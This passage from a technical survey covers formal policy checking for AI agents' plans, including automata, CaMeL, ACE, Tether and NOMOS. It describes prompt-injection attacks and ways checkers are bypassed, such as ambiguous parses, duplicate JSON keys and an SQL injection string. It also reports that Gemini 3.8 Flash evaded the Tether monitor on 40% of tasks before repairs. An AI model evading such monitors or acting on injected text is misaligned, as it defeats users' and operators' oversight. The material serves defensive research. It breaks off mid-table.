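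The main drawback was that tasks took longer. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548. Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds per task, while the deterministic checks took less than a millisecond per step.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from comparing data values. Sapien also restricts the order of calls and fixes some arguments to constants, and weak MSO can express both constraints. In addition, Sapien's policy writer had a second attempt to correct each draft, while the allowlist's policy writer did not. Tiffany and colleagues do not report an experiment that removes only the data comparisons, which would measure what an agent loses under a purely regular policy.

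Most of the attacks Sapien failed to rule out would also defeat every extension described above. The attack depended on meaning in 82.1% of these failures on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon. Usually the harmful part was the text of a message or file, and in other cases the user had told the agent to follow instructions from a source the attacker controlled. Another 16.1% on AgentDojo used read-only tools that the policies had left unrestricted so that agents could explore. In the remaining 1.8% on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon, Sapien's language could have expressed a tighter policy than the one the model wrote.

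Part of a Sapien policy could still be verified in advance. If a program assumes that each Python predicate may return true or false and that each hole permits any calls, the policy reduces to an ordinary regular expression over tool calls with constant arguments. An emptiness test could then prove that some attacks, such as paying before reading the invoices, are impossible whatever the predicates return. The researchers' check for forbidden tools is a simple case of this. The language model's search and the manual decisions would be needed only for attacks that depend on the values themselves.

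## From text to tree and from tree to real-world effect

An automaton's verdict applies only to the tree it reads, but a model produces text, and the company cares about what its tools do. Even a correct constraint gives no protection if the tools act on a different tree from the one the automaton checked, or if an action has effects that its label doesn't show.

### One text with two trees

The toy language's grammar gives every plan exactly one tree. It would lose this property if a designer dropped the brackets after `ask`, so that the rule became

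```
step → "ask" plan
```

The text `read; ask skip; send` would then have two trees:

| Tree | What the user approves | State at the root | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| seq(seq(read, ask(skip)), send) | only the `skip` | 111 | reject |
| seq(read, ask(seq(skip, send))) | the `skip` and the `send` | 100 | accept |

If the checker builds the second tree and the software that runs the plan builds the first, the agent opens the file, asks the user about a step that does nothing, and then emails the outsider. This mismatch could easily happen. Yacc, the parser generator that YakYak extends, warns of a conflict in this grammar and by default lets `ask` cover as much text as possible, which gives the second tree. A programmer who writes the other parser by hand may well choose the first.

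No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary context-free grammar is ambiguous. But deterministic grammars are never ambiguous, so an engineer can use only those and reject any grammar for which the parser generator reports a conflict. If the format has to remain ambiguous, the checker can require every parse to meet the constraint. The parse trees of a single text form a regular tree language, so a program can intersect that language with the automaton for violations and test whether the result is empty. In the example, the program finds the first tree and blocks the text.

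Parsers can also produce different trees from the same text even when the format's grammar is unambiguous. In the call `{"tool": "skip", "tool": "send"}`, a checker whose parser keeps only the first of two duplicate keys finds a harmless `skip`, while an application whose parser keeps only the last one sends an email. A formula that forbids duplicate keys helps only if the checker's parser keeps both keys in the tree.

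*Spinner* (2021) demonstrates such a failure in Diglossia, a tool that detects attacks on databases by comparing two parse trees of each query. Its parser could not handle a query nested after the keyword `IN` and produced a broken tree without reporting an error. The attacker's query was an unknown node in that tree, and the tool missed the attack.

### Command injection as a change of tree

Attackers exploited the gap between text and tree long before language models existed. In 2006, Su and Wassermann, in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, gave the first formal definition of command injection, an attack in which input that a program pastes into a command changes the command's structure. One of their examples is a login page that builds a database query from a name and a password. An attacker enters `badguy` as the name and `' OR 'a'='a` as the password, and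 the query's condition becomes

```
name='badguy' AND password='' OR 'a'='a'
```

`AND` binds more tightly than `OR`, so the condition is true for every account. *Command injection attacks, continuations, and the Lambek calculus* (2016) explains this as a rearrangement of the tree. The programmer expects the input to become a leaf below the comparison with `password`, but the `OR` ends up above that comparison and makes it irrelevant.

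By Su and Wassermann's definition, a query is an attack if it parses but some piece of input is not exactly the text below a single node of a permitted kind. Weak MSO can state the condition for a safe query. If `input` marks the leaves that came from one piece of input, the formula is

```
∃x( permitted(x) ∧ ∀y( leaf(y) → (input(y) ↔ within(y,x)) ) )
```

Su and Wassermann enforce the condition with a grammar instead of a formula. Their program, SqlCheck, surrounds each piece of input with random four-letter markers. It parses the finished query with a grammar in which a pair of markers may enclose only one permitted symbol. They proved that this blocks exactly the attacks and the malformed queries. In tests on five web applications, each in a PHP and a JSP version, it blocked all 18,424 attacks per language and allowed all 3,824 legitimate queries. It took about three milliseconds per query.

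In *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), Ray and Ligatti objected that a changed tree is neither necessary nor sufficient for an attack. If a query compares a PIN with the user's input, an attacker can enter `exit()`, which is a complete function call and fits below one node. Conversely, a program may join a file name and an extension from two inputs into one quoted string. Neither input is then a whole string, so SqlCheck reports an attack although nobody has injected any code. Ray and Ligatti propose instead that input is harmless only if it forms part of a finished value, such as a number or a quoted string. Su and Wassermann do let engineers exclude function calls from the permitted nodes, but Ray and Ligatti doubt that an engineer would know which kinds to exclude. For a plan checker, the `exit()` example means that the policy must keep pasted text inside one subtree and also restrict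 what that subtree contains.

The same problem arises for agents whenever a tool accepts commands as text. An automaton for plans may treat the argument of a database tool as one leaf labelled `string`, while the database parses that string into a tree. To constrain the query, an engineer has to parse the argument too and attach the resulting tree to the plan's tree.

The most reliable remedy is to parse the text once and run the plan directly from the checked tree. If a tool accepts only text, the application can discard the model's text and print the checked tree in a fixed form, with every bracket written out and no duplicate keys. The tool still uses its own parser, but the printed text avoids many of the constructs that parsers interpret differently. Su and Wassermann also considered building their check into the database's own parser, which would leave only one parser to trust. They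 advised against it because an application that moved to another database could lose its protection without the programmer noticing.

### Why the text of a program does not settle its behaviour

Even with the right tree, a checker may be unable to determine what the output will do. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide any property of what arbitrary programs compute, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, if a checker could decide whether a program ever sends an email, it could also decide whether a program finishes. Given any program that sends no email, we could add a `send` at the end, and the new program would send an email exactly if the original one finishes. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide which programs finish, so no such checker exists.

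Alfonseca and colleagues argued that it is mathematically impossible to ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never performs an unsafe action. The impossibility concerns a single procedure that must give the right answer for every program. An engineer can avoid it by choosing a plan language too simple to express the hard cases, or by letting the checker reject some safe programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks, disputes press summaries that presented the argument as ruling out safe design altogether.

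Neither option is easy for an agent that works through a command line, because a short command can start a program of any complexity. Researchers at Google and two universities therefore built the system described in *Tether*, which infers what a command does by running it in isolation.

Their example has three commands. The first uploads a harmless status report to an outside website. The second copies a confidential inventory over the report. The third repeats the first character for character, but now it leaks the inventory. No rule that examines one command at a time can allow the first command and block the third. A formula with `before` could relate the copy to the later upload if both were nodes of one plan, but not if the agent had hidden the copy inside a script.

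Tether runs each command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests that a program makes to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`. Each file has a confidentiality label, and a copy of a file gets the same label. If the policy permits the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise, it discards both. System calls do not show which bytes of a file a program used, so Tether over-approximates by assuming that data flowed from one file to another whenever a script reads the first and later writes the second.

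The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents, some with a hidden harmful task and some without. They compared Tether with Auto Mode in Claude Code, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) reviews commands:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
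| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Most of Tether's false alarms involved unrequested edits to protected files, such as changes made while installing software. Another 17 came from whole-disk searches, which open secret files even if the agent never uses their contents.

The perfect score applies only to runs in which every action was of a kind Tether can trace. The researchers excluded runs with background processes or database queries, though a stricter policy can block those channels entirely. They also excluded attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. By their count, 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require judging content, which no formal monitor can do. They also refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark runs, so the figures may overstate how well it would do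 on unfamiliar attacks.

The researchers used the proof method described earlier to establish seven guarantees about the policy, such as that secret data never reaches the agent. But these proofs start from the abstract actions, and the translation from system calls into those actions has only been tested. In one test, Gemini 3.8 Flash tried to get around the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate was 40% against an early version and fell to zero after two rounds of repairs, which fixed gaps such as untracked links between files.

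### Where the syntax is enough

Tether has to wait for each command because it cannot predict the command's effects. If a plan consists of known actions joined by sequence, choice and loops, a tree automaton can check every possible run in advance. The engineer first describes the rule as a monitor, a finite automaton that reads a run's actions one at a time.

A small example language has the actions `read`, `send` and `skip`, but not `ask`, and a rule that no `send` may follow a `read`. The monitor has three states: 0 before any `read`, 1 after a `read`, and 2 after a violation. A `read` moves it from 0 to 1, a `send` moves it from 1 to 2, and nothing moves it out of 2.

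A part of a plan can begin when the monitor is in any state, and it may have many possible runs. The tree automaton therefore gives each subtree p a relation R(p), the set of all pairs (i, j) such that some run of p takes the monitor from state i to state j. It computes these relations from the leaves up:

```
R(action)       =  the monitor's own transitions for that action
R(seq(p,q))     =  R(p) followed by R(q)
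R(choice(p,q))  =  R(p) ∪ R(q)
R(loop(p))      =  zero or more repetitions of R(p)
```

The table shows the results for a few plans. A run that starts in state 2 always ends there.

| Plan | From 0, it can end in | From 1, it can end in |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | 1 | 1 |
| `send` | 0 | 2 |
| choice(read, send) | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| seq(send, read) | 1 | 2 |
| loop(seq(send, read)) | 0, 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

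A plan obeys the rule if its relation does not contain the pair (0, 2). The automaton accepts choice(read, send) because no run takes both branches. It accepts seq(send, read) but rejects a loop around it, because the second pass breaks the rule. The formula `before` needed one repair for branches and another for loops, but the four equations here cover both.

A monitor with m states has at most 2^(m²) relations, which is 512 for three states. Because this number is finite, the relations can serve as the states of a deterministic tree automaton. "Every possible run obeys the monitor" is therefore a regular tree property, and some weak MSO formula expresses it. An engineer can apply all the earlier checks to it, such as whether a plan grammar already guarantees the rule. The limit rises to about 33.6 million relations for five monitor states, but a program that checks one finished plan doesn't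 need to list them all. It can compute each node's relation as it goes and store it in 25 bits.

The same method covers obligations that a plan must meet before it ends. If an agent must close every support ticket it opens, and the system allows only one open ticket at a time, the monitor's state records whether a ticket is open. The automaton rejects a plan if the plan's relation pairs the starting state with "open".

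The union for choices treats both arms as possible and ignores the condition that selects between them. This over-approximation never causes a missed violation, but it causes false alarms. For example, a plan might first read a file if a request is urgent, and then send an email if the request is not urgent. No run does both, but the automaton combines the `read` from the first choice with the `send` from the second and rejects the plan. The model could avoid this by merging the two choices into one that reads if the request is urgent and sends otherwise.

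An engineer can also make the automaton more precise. If a condition cannot change while the plan runs, the automaton can keep one relation for when it is true and another for when it is false. With k such conditions, it needs 2ᵏ relations per node, so this is practical only for a few conditions. Loops cause similar false alarms. The automaton rejects loop(seq(send, read)) even if the loop's list will always have one item.

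### CaMeL and ACE: making models write checkable plans

These checks require a model to write its whole plan before it acts. Several security systems already make models do this, mainly to stop malicious text in emails or web pages from changing what an agent does.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, uses two language models. One receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The other extracts information from untrusted text, such as an address from an email, but cannot call tools. An interpreter runs the plan from its syntax tree and labels each value with its origin and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their labels. An attacker who controls an email can therefore change a value that the plan uses, but cannot add a step to the plan.

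CaMeL checks each call only when the plan reaches it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. It turns the plan's syntax tree into a finite-state model and uses an existing model checker, nuXmv, to test rules about the order of events on every path. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions of branches and loops, so it can block safe plans, as the path construction above can. If a rule fails, nuXmv returns a path that breaks it, and the first language model uses this path to repair the plan.

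Nikolaou and colleagues could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo this way. The other six depend on facts that nobody knows before the plan runs, such as who has access to a shared file. The researchers then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. The plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems in 22 tasks. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, accepting 42 plans and blocking 17.

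A second test, based on the work of a security analyst, showed the advantage of checking whole plans. One of its seven rules was that the agent must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote one unsafe plan for each rule. Their program caught all seven, whereas a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They had chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to express, so the test shows what the method can do but not how often agents need it.

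ACE, a system that Li, Mallick and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, also guards against malicious apps. An app's description can contain instructions, such as a command to leave a competitor's app out of the plan. ACE therefore has a model write an abstract plan from the user's request without seeing which apps are installed. The plan calls imaginary apps such as `DocumentLoader`. A second step matches each of these with an installed app, considering every pair separately so that one app's description cannot affect another's chances of being chosen.

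ACE then checks where confidential data can flow. It translates the plan into a simpler language with single steps, sequences and loops, and works out which labels each variable can acquire. In one example, a loop sends a variable over the network and then loads bank details into it, so the first pass is harmless but the second leaks the details, as with the loop around `send; read`. ACE finds the leak by repeating its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. If a plan tests a secret and writes 0 or 1 depending on the answer, the written value reveals something about the secret even though no step copies it. A monitor of actions would miss this leak, but ACE covers it by adding the condition's label to everything written inside the branch.

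In 1,054 test cases from the benchmark InjecAgent, ACE never ran an app that the attacker's text had asked for. This supports planning before reading untrusted data more than it supports the flow analysis, because an injected instruction could not change the plan. ACE used the right app in 60% to 85% of these cases, depending on the models used, all from 2024 and 2025. On a separate benchmark of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached the correct result in at least 80% of cases.

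Python weakens the guarantees of both designs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's flexible types, its exceptions and its programs' ability to inspect and change themselves make code hard to analyze before it runs, and recommends a dedicated plan language. Li and colleagues restrict Python heavily, allowing no `break` statements and only simple loop conditions, but they acknowledge that they still cannot formally guarantee the soundness of their privacy check. They too suggest a language with precisely defined semantics. The JSON plan language of Girrens and Wang is closer to such a language, and its fixed set of step types would also suit a tree automaton better.

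### The dispute over guarantees about the world

There is wider dispute about how much such proofs could contribute to AI safety. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI should have to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a specification of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that proves or bounds the system's compliance. The guarantee holds relative to the world model, which should include every relevant effect and over-approximate it where feasible.

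Their main argument is that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. For example, OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

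Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain internal faults in the landing software, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson thinks that proving a threat such as a new virus harmless would require simulating human bodies for years, while the state of the art in 2022 was a simulation of one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

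A reader replied to Dickson's essay that it attacks a stronger claim than supporters need. Verifying that a DNA synthesiser refuses to produce certain known pathogens does not require simulating a human body. Constraints on plans are similarly narrow. A proof that every `send` after a `read` lies inside an `ask` concerns only symbols, and both sides can accept it. They would disagree about how much safety it provides, which depends on whether the parser, the approval dialog and the tools behave as the labels assume. Dalrymple and colleagues would call those assumptions the world model. Engineers can at least test them for software tools, as Tether did for its translation of system calls, but no comparable test exists for an email's effect on its reader.

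Some critics support verification for software itself. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified programs but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. Dalrymple's own programme, Safeguarded AI, which is funded by the British research agency ARIA, has since moved towards tools for writing such programs. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had abandoned plans for a dedicated machine-learning team because ordinary progress in AI would probably soon supply many of the capabilities the team was meant to develop. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which large numbers of AI agents could produce formally verified software and other artifacts.

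## Getting from a written rule to the right formula

A check proves only that the formula holds. If an engineer mistranslates a company's rule, the proof is valid, but the agent can still do what the rule was supposed to prevent. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance.

### One rule, three formulas

To formalise the rule "confirm before deleting anything important", an engineer first has to decide which nodes count as deletions. A call to a `delete_file` tool obviously does, but overwriting a file with an empty one destroys the same data. A shell command can also delete files without any node in the tree recording the deletion.

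The word "important" is harder to formalize because it depends on a file's contents, which the tree usually omits. The engineer could list protected folders and have the application label each deletion `delete` or `tidy` before the check. Treating every deletion as important is simpler, but users would have to approve the removal of every temporary file.

Suppose these decisions leave one label, `delete`, for the deletions that matter. The engineer still has to formalise "confirm before", and there are at least two plausible ways to do it:

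```
earlier:  ∀y( delete(y) → ∃z( ask(z) ∧ before(z,y) ) )
inside:   ∀y( delete(y) → ∃z( ask(z) ∧ above(z,y) ) )
```

The formula `earlier` is closer to the English. It would suit a log of a finished run, in which the user's approval is an event that precedes the deletion. For plans in the toy language, it wrongly accepts `ask(skip); delete`, which deletes the file even if the user says no, and wrongly rejects `ask(delete)`, because the `ask` is above the deletion in the tree, not before it. Inclusion checks between the two formulas would return plans like these as witnesses.

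The formula `inside` leaves another question open, which is whether one approval can cover several deletions. If each deletion needs its own, the formula becomes:

```
own:  ∀y( delete(y) → ∃z( ask(z) ∧ above(z,y)
                        ∧ ∀x((delete(x) ∧ above(z,x)) → x = y) ) )
```

| Plan | `earlier` | `inside` | `own` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `ask(skip); delete` | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| `ask(delete)` | rejects | accepts | accepts |
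| `ask(delete; delete)` | rejects | accepts | rejects |

The English rule does not settle whether the last plan is acceptable, so someone at the company has to decide. The same question would arise if the plan language had loops. `own` would accept ask(loop(delete)), where a single `delete` node might remove a thousand files after one approval. To prevent this, the engineer would have to forbid loops between the `ask` and the `delete`.

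### How accurately language models translate

Language models can write such formulas, and they have improved quickly. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, citing a benchmark on which models from 2024 got only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations semantically correct. That benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), had models translate English descriptions of small tasks, such as restacking blocks, into PDDL, a language that describes a planning problem by its objects, starting state and goal. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% parsed and 94.4% described a solvable problem, but only 24.8% described the right one. Gemma 2 27B got 34.2% right after training on the task. Many errors came from models adding object types that the domain did not have.

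Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium problems, allowing up to two rounds of repair. GPT-5.5 got 93% right, or 98% with a worked example in the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right. The much smaller GPT-4.1-mini got 27% right, or 42% with the example. The survey's figures are therefore out of date for strong models, at least on text that is already this close to formal language.

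In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) collected 90 informal goals for testing video games, more than half of them from colleagues who had never used PDDL. Six models from 2025 handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly. Half of the goals could not be expressed in the given domain, and the right response was to say so, but each model wrote a formula for two to four of these 45. The same error would be dangerous in weak MSO, which cannot express rules such as "pay only someone the user named", because a model might offer a similar-looking formula that means something else.

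*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that models succeed less often at translating natural language into temporal logic as formulas get longer, operators nest more deeply, and the equivalent automaton grows. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) studied models small enough to run on a company's own computers. Without help, the best of them, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote valid syntax for 95.7% of 70 requirements but captured the expected meaning of only 68.5%.

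A better model cannot remove ambiguity in the rule itself. Andresel and colleagues give the example "every request is followed by a grant", which could mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at any later time. Asking another model to review the translation isn't a reliable fix either. Rosa and colleagues examined 24 translations by hand, and their reviewing model's verdicts matched theirs on 13.

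In December 2026, we searched for work on language models translating English into MSO and found only studies of first-order and temporal logic. We also know of no study of how well people write weak MSO. A benchmark for translating English into weak MSO would be easy to grade, because one algorithm decides whether any two weak MSO formulas are equivalent. Zuo and colleagues, by contrast, had to design an equivalence test for planning problems and adapt it to each of their three domains.

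### NOMOS: enforcing what a model extracted

*NOMOS* provides the most detailed evidence of what goes wrong when software enforces a model's translation literally. It used the written policies of a simulated airline and retailer from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters, was run five times on each policy to turn its clauses into candidate rules. Each rule names some tools and a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has not been authenticated". Ordinary code then compared the candidates with the tools' schemas.

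The code repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 airline candidates (36.7%) and 7 of the 53 retail candidates (13.2%) for structural faults. The faulty rules named real tools but could not work as intended. For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no user could be authenticated. The code fixed the rule by exempting those two tools. After the code merged duplicates and dropped candidates that too few of the five readings supported, ten airline rules and five retail rules remained.

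The developers also removed all the checks on a separate set of candidates, and eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not function.

With the checked rules in force, violations fell sharply. The developers measured them with separate, hand-written rules, as a share of the calls that change data. The result depends on whether the policy requires a confirmation for each change or one for a whole batch, which is the difference between `own` and `inside`:

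| Policy and reading | No enforcement | NOMOS |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, one confirmation per change | 66.3% | 2.6% |
| Airline, one per batch | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Retail, one per change | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Retail, one per batch | 13.6% | 5.3% |

More than two-fifths of the airline agent's apparent violations thus depend on how one reads a single clause. The airline agent made only a third as many changes under NOMOS, because the rules blocked 226 attempts. It still completed more tasks, 47.6% compared with 39.2%, though the gain is statistically significant only when success is measured over two to four repeated attempts at the same task. Success on retail tasks hardly changed.

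The hand-written rules were an imperfect standard for checking the compiled ones. The airline's policy says that basic economy flights cannot be modified, but it lets these passengers change cabin. Both the compiled rule and its hand-written counterpart wrongly forbid any update to such a booking. The two sets of rules agreed on all 228 airline calls that the compiled rules would have refused, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake. The developers found it when they had a stronger model review refused calls against the full policy.

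### Which faults an automaton would find

If an engineer represents NOMOS's conditions as labels in a plan, emptiness and inclusion checks can find most of the structural faults:

| Fault | Check that finds it |
|---|---|
| The authentication rule blocks the tools that authenticate | For each tool, does any permitted plan call it? |
| Two rules each block the tool that would satisfy the other | The same check, on the whole policy |
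| A rule requires authentication, but no tool provides it | The same check |
| Looking up a flight requires the user's confirmation | Does any permitted plan look up a flight without one? |
| A rule tests an argument that the tool doesn't have, so it never applies | Does the grammar already guarantee the rule? |

A program can run the check in the first three rows for every tool without knowing the policy's purpose. In one respect this goes further than NOMOS, which checks for deadlocks one rule at a time. When its developers wrote two rules that block each other, the software loaded both without reporting a problem.

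The fault in the last row caused failures in the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, the benchmark with malicious instructions, where rules that never applied let 15 of 105 attacks through. Repairing the rules stopped all 15 but cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the repaired rules blocked actions on any channel or link that the user had not named. Automata could have detected the fault, but that would not have shown whether the repair was worthwhile.

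No general check would have caught the worst mistake in a third policy, for a telecom company. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiled rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are appropriate. The rule can be satisfied, is not redundant and need not contradict any other rule. Asking whether the compiled policy permits a payment request for an overdue bill would expose the mistake, but an engineer who thought to ask that would probably have noticed it anyway.

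NOMOS replayed recorded conversations in which an agent without enforcement had completed its task, and found that the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in them. Recorded successes are useful because they supply examples of legitimate work that nobody had to think of in advance. They are imperfect, however, because an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. Replaying them to look for refusals also cannot reveal a rule that is too weak, because such a rule refuses too little.

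### Translating agent instructions into Cedar

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates instructions into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. One model writes the rules. A deterministic program checks their syntax, compares them with the tools' schemas, and looks for rules that conflict or have no effect. Another model judges whether the rules match the original text. The first model then tries again, using the criticism from both.

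Mondl and colleagues tested this on a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records. Earlier researchers had written the policy with the help of a language model and coded 23 of its rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues translated more of it automatically, added some constraints from the earlier researchers' tool server, and replayed recorded runs. Their Cedar rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record, including runs on ordinary, harmless tasks.

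Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the policy. But a translation that wrongly prohibited nearly every change would produce the same numbers, and they didn't measure whether the blocked runs broke the policy or how many tasks an agent could still complete. They acknowledge that overly narrow rules could lead developers to switch the protection off.

### Front ends that people can read

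Few practitioners write weak MSO because its formulas can be much more complicated than the rules they express. For example, `own` uses three quantifiers for a rule that takes one line of English. An engineer can instead write the rule in an easier notation and have a program translate it into weak MSO.

**Temporal logic on finite traces** has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" for finite sequences of events. Temporal logic is already the most common formal basis in this field, used in 13 of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed. For a flat plan, the rule that no `send` may follow a `read` looks like this in temporal logic and in weak MSO:

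```
always( read → always ¬send )
∀x( read(x) → ∀y( before(x,y) → ¬send(y) ) )
```

Every temporal operator has a fixed first-order translation of this kind. For plans with branches and loops, a program can compile the temporal formula into a monitor, then use the earlier construction to check every possible run against that monitor. Dantas and colleagues describe a related tool, AgentProof, which compiles a small policy language into finite automata and checks agents' workflow graphs. Of 18 workflows, 55% failed a policy requiring human approval. Temporal logic cannot directly express "inside", so a rule about nesting needs separate events for the start and end of each `ask`.

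**Path patterns** handle nesting well. XPath, a notation for selecting parts of XML documents, would express a violation of `inside` as

```
//delete[not(ancestor::ask)]
```

which selects every `delete` that has no `ask` above it. A plan meets the rule if the pattern selects nothing. Patterns that use only labels and positions in the tree translate into first-order formulas. XPath can also compare text values, and a front end for weak MSO would have to exclude that.

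**Templates** require the least work from the user. An expert writes a formula once for a sentence with blanks, such as "every ___ must lie inside its own ___", and other people or a model only fill in the blanks. NL2LTL, a tool that translates English into temporal logic, works this way, and NOMOS's fixed list of conditions serves a similar purpose. The NOMOS developers report that models sometimes prohibited the permitted case when they wrote rules freely, and that the fixed list eliminated this error. However, the telecom rule looks very much like an example of the same error, so a template evidently cannot stop a model from choosing the wrong condition. Templates also cannot express rules that their author did not foresee.

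### Judging a formula by its examples

A manager who cannot read `own` can still say whether an agent should be allowed to run `ask(delete; delete)`, and such answers can help choose between translations. A model writes several candidate formulas, and a program tests them for equivalence. Whenever two differ, the program shows the manager a plan that only one of them accepts, then discards every formula that doesn't match the answer. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate, so choosing among ten takes at most nine questions. For the deletion rule, two questions are enough.

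Andresel and colleagues describe a similar tool for temporal logic, LLMon, which generates several interpretations of a requirement and shows the user sequences of events that distinguish them. Another tool, nl2spec, breaks a requirement into small parts and lets the user correct the translation of each one.

This procedure finds the right formula only if it is among the candidates. If all of them contain the same mistake, as both sets of airline rules did, no witness will expose it. A single witness can also be misleading. Suppose an engineer who wants `inside` writes "there is" instead of "for all" by mistake:

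```
∃y( delete(y) → ∃z( ask(z) ∧ above(z,y) ) )
```

This formula is true of any plan that contains a node other than a `delete`, because the "if" part is false for that node. If the engineer asks for a plan that the formula forbids, the program returns the one-step plan `delete`. This result looks right because the correct formula also forbids that plan. But the faulty formula forbids no other plan, and even `delete; delete` passes. The engineer can catch the mistake by asking for a second forbidden plan, or by testing whether the automaton for the negated formula accepts exactly one tree.

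## Comparison with the policy languages used for AI agents

Engineers who write policies for agents today use other languages, some of which can express rules that weak MSO cannot. The right language depends partly on the shape of the agent's behaviour. Most agents make one tool call, wait for the result and then choose the next call, so their behaviour is a sequence. On sequences, weak MSO formulas compile into ordinary finite automata, so an engineer doesn't need tree automata.

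A sequence can represent nesting of limited depth. If a log records the start and end of every `ask`, and at most three can be open at once, a finite automaton can check the running constraint by counting the open ones and tracking whether a `read` has occurred. Without a limit on depth, the check needs a stack or a tree. Nested tool arguments, programs, complete plans and agents that delegate work to other agents can exceed any fixed depth.

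### Temporal logic: AgentLTL and MENTOR

Temporal logic suits agents that act one call at a time. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step as a tool's name, its arguments, its result and its position in the run. A rule can require, for example, that a citation eventually follow every search. Rules can also quantify over values in the record and call functions the engineer has written. One rule requires every identifier, file path and number in the agent's final answer to appear in some tool's output. Weak MSO cannot express this rule because it cannot compare data values. However, a refusal that mentions no such values also satisfies the rule.

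A program can easily evaluate these rules on a finished run, but no algorithm can decide in general whether one rule implies another, because the functions can be arbitrary code. AgentLTL checks before each call whether the call would break a rule. A rule that something must eventually happen cannot fail until the run ends, so AgentLTL checks it afterwards.

Compliance can depend on how a system responds to violations as well as on the rules themselves. Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on synthetic workflows with arithmetic tools and scored each run by the weighted share of constraints it met. In one setting, the system blocked a violating call with a warning but let the model insist on making it. Average compliance rose for five models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which went from 0.60 to 0.87. In a stricter setting, the system ended the run after three violations of the same constraint.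 Three models then complied less than they had without enforcement, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped to 0.53.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) handles obligations while the agent is still working. The system translates a company manual into temporal formulas about the order of calls and into separate conditions on their arguments. In the paper's example, a travel agent must check the distance before booking, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent trip with no economy seat available.

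A program compiles the temporal formulas into a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses their results. It solves the game in advance and marks, at each position, the calls that make a violation unavoidable and the calls that bring an unfinished duty closer to completion. If the agent tries to book a train first, MENTOR blocks the call and suggests checking the distance. It also refuses to let the agent finish while a duty is open. To find permitted values for arguments, it uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether conditions on numbers, strings and other data can all hold together.

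The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five runs succeeded and complied, with standard errors of five to eight points:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
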